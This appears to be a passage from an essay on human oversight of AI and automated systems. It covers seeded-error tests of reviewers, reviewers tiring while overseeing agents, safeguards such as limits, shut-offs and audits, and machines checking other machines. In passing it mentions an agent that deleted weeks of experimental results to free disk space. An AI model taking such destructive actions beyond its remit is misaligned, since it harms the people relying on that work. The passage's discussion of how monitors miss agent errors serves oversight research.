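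Airports have used seeded errors for many years, under the name *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the officer presses the alarm button, the software tells her whether it had added a threat. If it had, she inspects the bag again without the added picture. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The tests were taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years, and the software added a threat to 2.9 percent of the images. Adding threats also makes them less rare, which may counteract the prevalence effect.

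Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good officers from poor ones. They measured *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in ability and not from luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 tests per officer. A reliability of 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481. These figures follow a standard formula. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

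kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many tests. Officers averaged 345 tests in six months, which would usually be enough for 0.8. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job.

Officers who found more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real weapons through. But they found only 79 percent of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking one over time, than for estimating what share of real errors a reviewer catches.

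One possible reason for the gap is that seeded threats can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images with seeded threats and judged 34 percent to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but 8 percent when it had added the threat to a bag. An office that seeded errors by changing digits at random might similarly teach its clerks to look for odd digits.

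The airport's records could not show the officers' false alarm rates, because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the software kept only a total of the bags they stopped. Buser and colleagues suggest mixing in complete, prepared images of bags, some of which contain no threat.

Offices should test reviewers by planting some decisions that are too harsh and others that are too lenient. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague only when the mark was too harsh, so a test with only lenient marks would have missed the effect.

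Seeding also takes time away from real cases, and someone must withdraw every seeded error that the reviewer approves before it harms anybody. Buser and colleagues also warn that if officers only ever see threats added by the software, they may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it isn't a test. The researchers recommend continuing to send testers through with real items.

### Studies of how people oversee AI

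Mitchell and colleagues would also plant errors in the work of AI agents and use missed ones as a signal that the overseer needs a break, different work or more training. Their position paper argues that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. Their many other proposals include showing related actions in one batch, asking the user at risky moments what evidence would change her mind, and using software for any check that needs no judgment. They base these proposals on earlier research into automation and have not tested them together.

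Employers could also monitor how reviewers work. If a reviewer spends less time on each case but approves as many, or takes no longer over a complicated plan than a simple one, she may have stopped checking properly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. A reviewer who is timed could, for example, leave a file open without reading it.

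Poor review might make agents harder to oversee. Developers train many AI models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and developers count each approval as a success, training will produce more such plans. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as possible but have not observed it. They propose that developers train on approvals only after checking them against independent measures of how well people reviewed.

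Reviewers may also misunderstand the job. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of marking had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, which they found inefficient and frustrating. When they then designed screens to suit them better, all four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so that they could concentrate on the important ones, and two deliberately left out a button to accept or reject each answer. That might discourage people from marking everything again, but the workshops did not test how many errors they would catch with the new designs.

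*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference. After two months, the researchers added several features, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page where tutors could share interesting ones. The filter made the work more varied, and the page gave the tutors a sense of community.

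The tutors still had doubts, understandably, because their comments had led to only one revision of the assistant. The study was small, had no comparison group and did not measure how many mistakes the tutors found. Still, people probably won't keep looking carefully for errors if reporting them changes nothing. A better screen can't solve that problem unless the employer acts on the reports.

### Safeguards before and after the decision

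Limits on what a system may do can prevent harm even if nobody notices the error. The agent that deleted weeks of experimental results to free disk space could not have done so if it had been allowed to delete only files it had created. But limits don't prevent harm from the actions they allow. A benefits program limited to paying £500 at a time can still refuse thousands of valid claims. Limits tight enough to rule out every serious mistake may also stop the system from doing anything useful.

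An automatic shut-off halts a system when some measurement leaves its normal range. For example, a program could stop if it accused twice the usual number of people of fraud in one day, a jump that a clerk who reads one file at a time might never notice. The shut-off would not catch an error that made the program accuse the wrong people in the usual numbers. Stopping can also be dangerous, as with a city's ambulance dispatch.

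Tesla has used a kind of shut-off that responds to the driver's inattention. In 2023 it recalled two million cars after US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of its driver-assistance software apparently played a role. An update added more alerts and eventually suspended the automatic steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When Kahn and colleagues described the recall in 2024, it was not clear whether the changes had worked, and regulators had opened a new investigation.

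Reversible actions give people time to discover a mistake that the reviewer approved. An agent can move files to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, and a bank can hold a large transfer overnight. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and some consequences can't be undone. For example, a claimant may receive all the money she is owed only after her landlord has evicted her.

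In a staged release, an organisation first uses a system on a few cases and expands its use if the results are good. The Singapore Consensus recommends a similar approach for agents, with developers relaxing approval requirements as the agents prove reliable. This limits the harm from faults that appear early, but a small trial will often miss rare ones. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a trial of 500 cases has only a 39 percent chance of including it, and a trial of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. Someone must still recognise the fault when it occurs. A trial also can't reveal problems that arise only when many people use the system or after conditions change.

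A statistical audit looks for patterns across many outcomes. Kahn and colleagues mention the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Missing money at one branch might look like theft, but it was much less likely that hundreds of the people running them had become thieves. An auditor who looked at all the cases together would have had good reason to suspect the software.

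Gaube and colleagues would audit systems for declining accuracy and unfair differences between groups, and would have compliance officers step in when a system breaks legal or contractual rules. In a hospital, a compliance officer could use patients' reports to require retraining. But audits find most errors only after they have done harm. They also need observable outcomes, and courts can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

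Appeals can bring in evidence that neither the machine nor the reviewer had. But they miss most errors in the claimant's favour, since few people complain about being overpaid. They also miss errors that people never hear about, such as when software doesn't show them a job advertisement.

These safeguards may not be enough for some uses. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, the people it kills cannot appeal, and a weapon's trial may not resemble a war. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, an article in War on the Rocks, suggests that there may be systems we should not use at all, such as killer robots that rely on facial recognition. Refusing to deploy a system avoids all of its errors, including ones that nobody has imagined. But people will still make their own errors, so refusal does harm if the system would have done better. The written justification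 that Green wants from agencies would be a good place to compare the system's errors with people's.

### When a system works better without a person

Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, also argues that if a weapon works better without a human in the loop, it is hard to justify keeping the human there for safety. Her example is ship defences that must respond faster than people can. She thinks the choice should depend on which arrangement works best, and she sees no moral difference between an officer who picks one target and an officer who describes in advance a class of targets for the machine to find, provided the evidence is equally good.

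Her argument is sound if "works better" means better in all the conditions in which people will use the system, but tests rarely cover all of them. In the heart-sound trial, doctors did worse than the program while it worked and better than it after it failed. A reviewer can therefore protect against a malfunction, and we can estimate how much this protection reduces performance while the program works.

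Suppose a machine is normally wrong 1 percent of the time, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors but wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct decisions. Her review raises the error rate from 1 to 5.35 percent. During a malfunction, when the machine is wrong half the time, her review lowers the error rate from 50 to 22.5 percent. If all errors are equally bad, her review is worthwhile only if the machine is malfunctioning more than about 14 percent of the time, and few organisations would keep a machine that malfunctioned that often. It would usually be better to let the machine decide without review while it works, and to use an audit or an automatic shut-off to bring in people when it fails.

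This calculation would favour the reviewer more if the errors she caught were much worse than the ones she added. It also holds only if something other than the reviewer can detect the malfunction. An army may not be able to rely on that in a new kind of war, so good test results are a weaker reason to remove the reviewer there than in a benefits office. Even there, she can help only if she has enough time and information. The officer who describes targets in advance has a related problem, because evidence that was good when he gave the order may be out of date when the weapon strikes.

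Davidovic's second argument applies even when people have plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators and change the display or the training when the operators make mistakes. For example, a machine might correctly identify a target that operators keep rejecting because something nearby looks like a school bus. If the developers removed that object from the display, the operators would start to agree with the machine. Accuracy in the tests would improve, but Davidovic doubts that people exercise meaningful control over a system adjusted to win their agreement.

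She is right to worry, because on another day the object might really be a school bus. Developers can still improve a display without weakening human control if they also test it with wrong outputs. The change has improved review if operators accept more correct targets and still reject as many wrong ones. If they accept more of both, it has only made them more compliant.

### Whether a second machine repeats the first one's errors

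An organisation can also have one machine check another. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents", which would alert users to problems in their dealings with an agent. But two machines trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

Suppose one machine makes 100 errors, and a second machine checking its work catches 90 percent of the errors that don't come from its own weaknesses. If none of the 100 come from those weaknesses, the checker will miss ten. If 40 come from a gap in training data that both machines share, it may miss all 40 and six of the other 60, or 46 in all.

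Results so far are mixed. The second model in Shin's radiology experiment restored every missing finding, and Anthropic's automatic checker blocked most dangerous commands, but the general-purpose models tested by Rahman and colleagues overlooked most of the agents' first mistakes in programming and computer-use runs. These results don't show how many of the misses came from weaknesses that both machines shared. Planted errors are a poor test of this because they don't arise from the first machine's weaknesses. A better test would use mistakes that the first machine actually made and people discovered in some other way, such as through appeals.

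Human reviewers can also share a machine's weaknesses, as Anthropic's testers seemed to with the commands its checker missed. The objection is therefore a reason to choose a checker, whether person or machine, that works differently from the first machine.

A fixed rule is about as different from a language model as a checker can be. A program that blocks any payment to an account in someone else's name will not share the model's blind spots, though it won't catch problems its programmers didn't anticipate. A checker that uses the same model as the first machine can still help if it has different information. For example, a checker that reads the whole file may find a letter missing from the first machine's summary.

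Checkers also raise false alarms. At the rate in Shin's experiment, 1,000 sound reports would produce about 125 alerts, and someone would still have to decide which alerts were correct.
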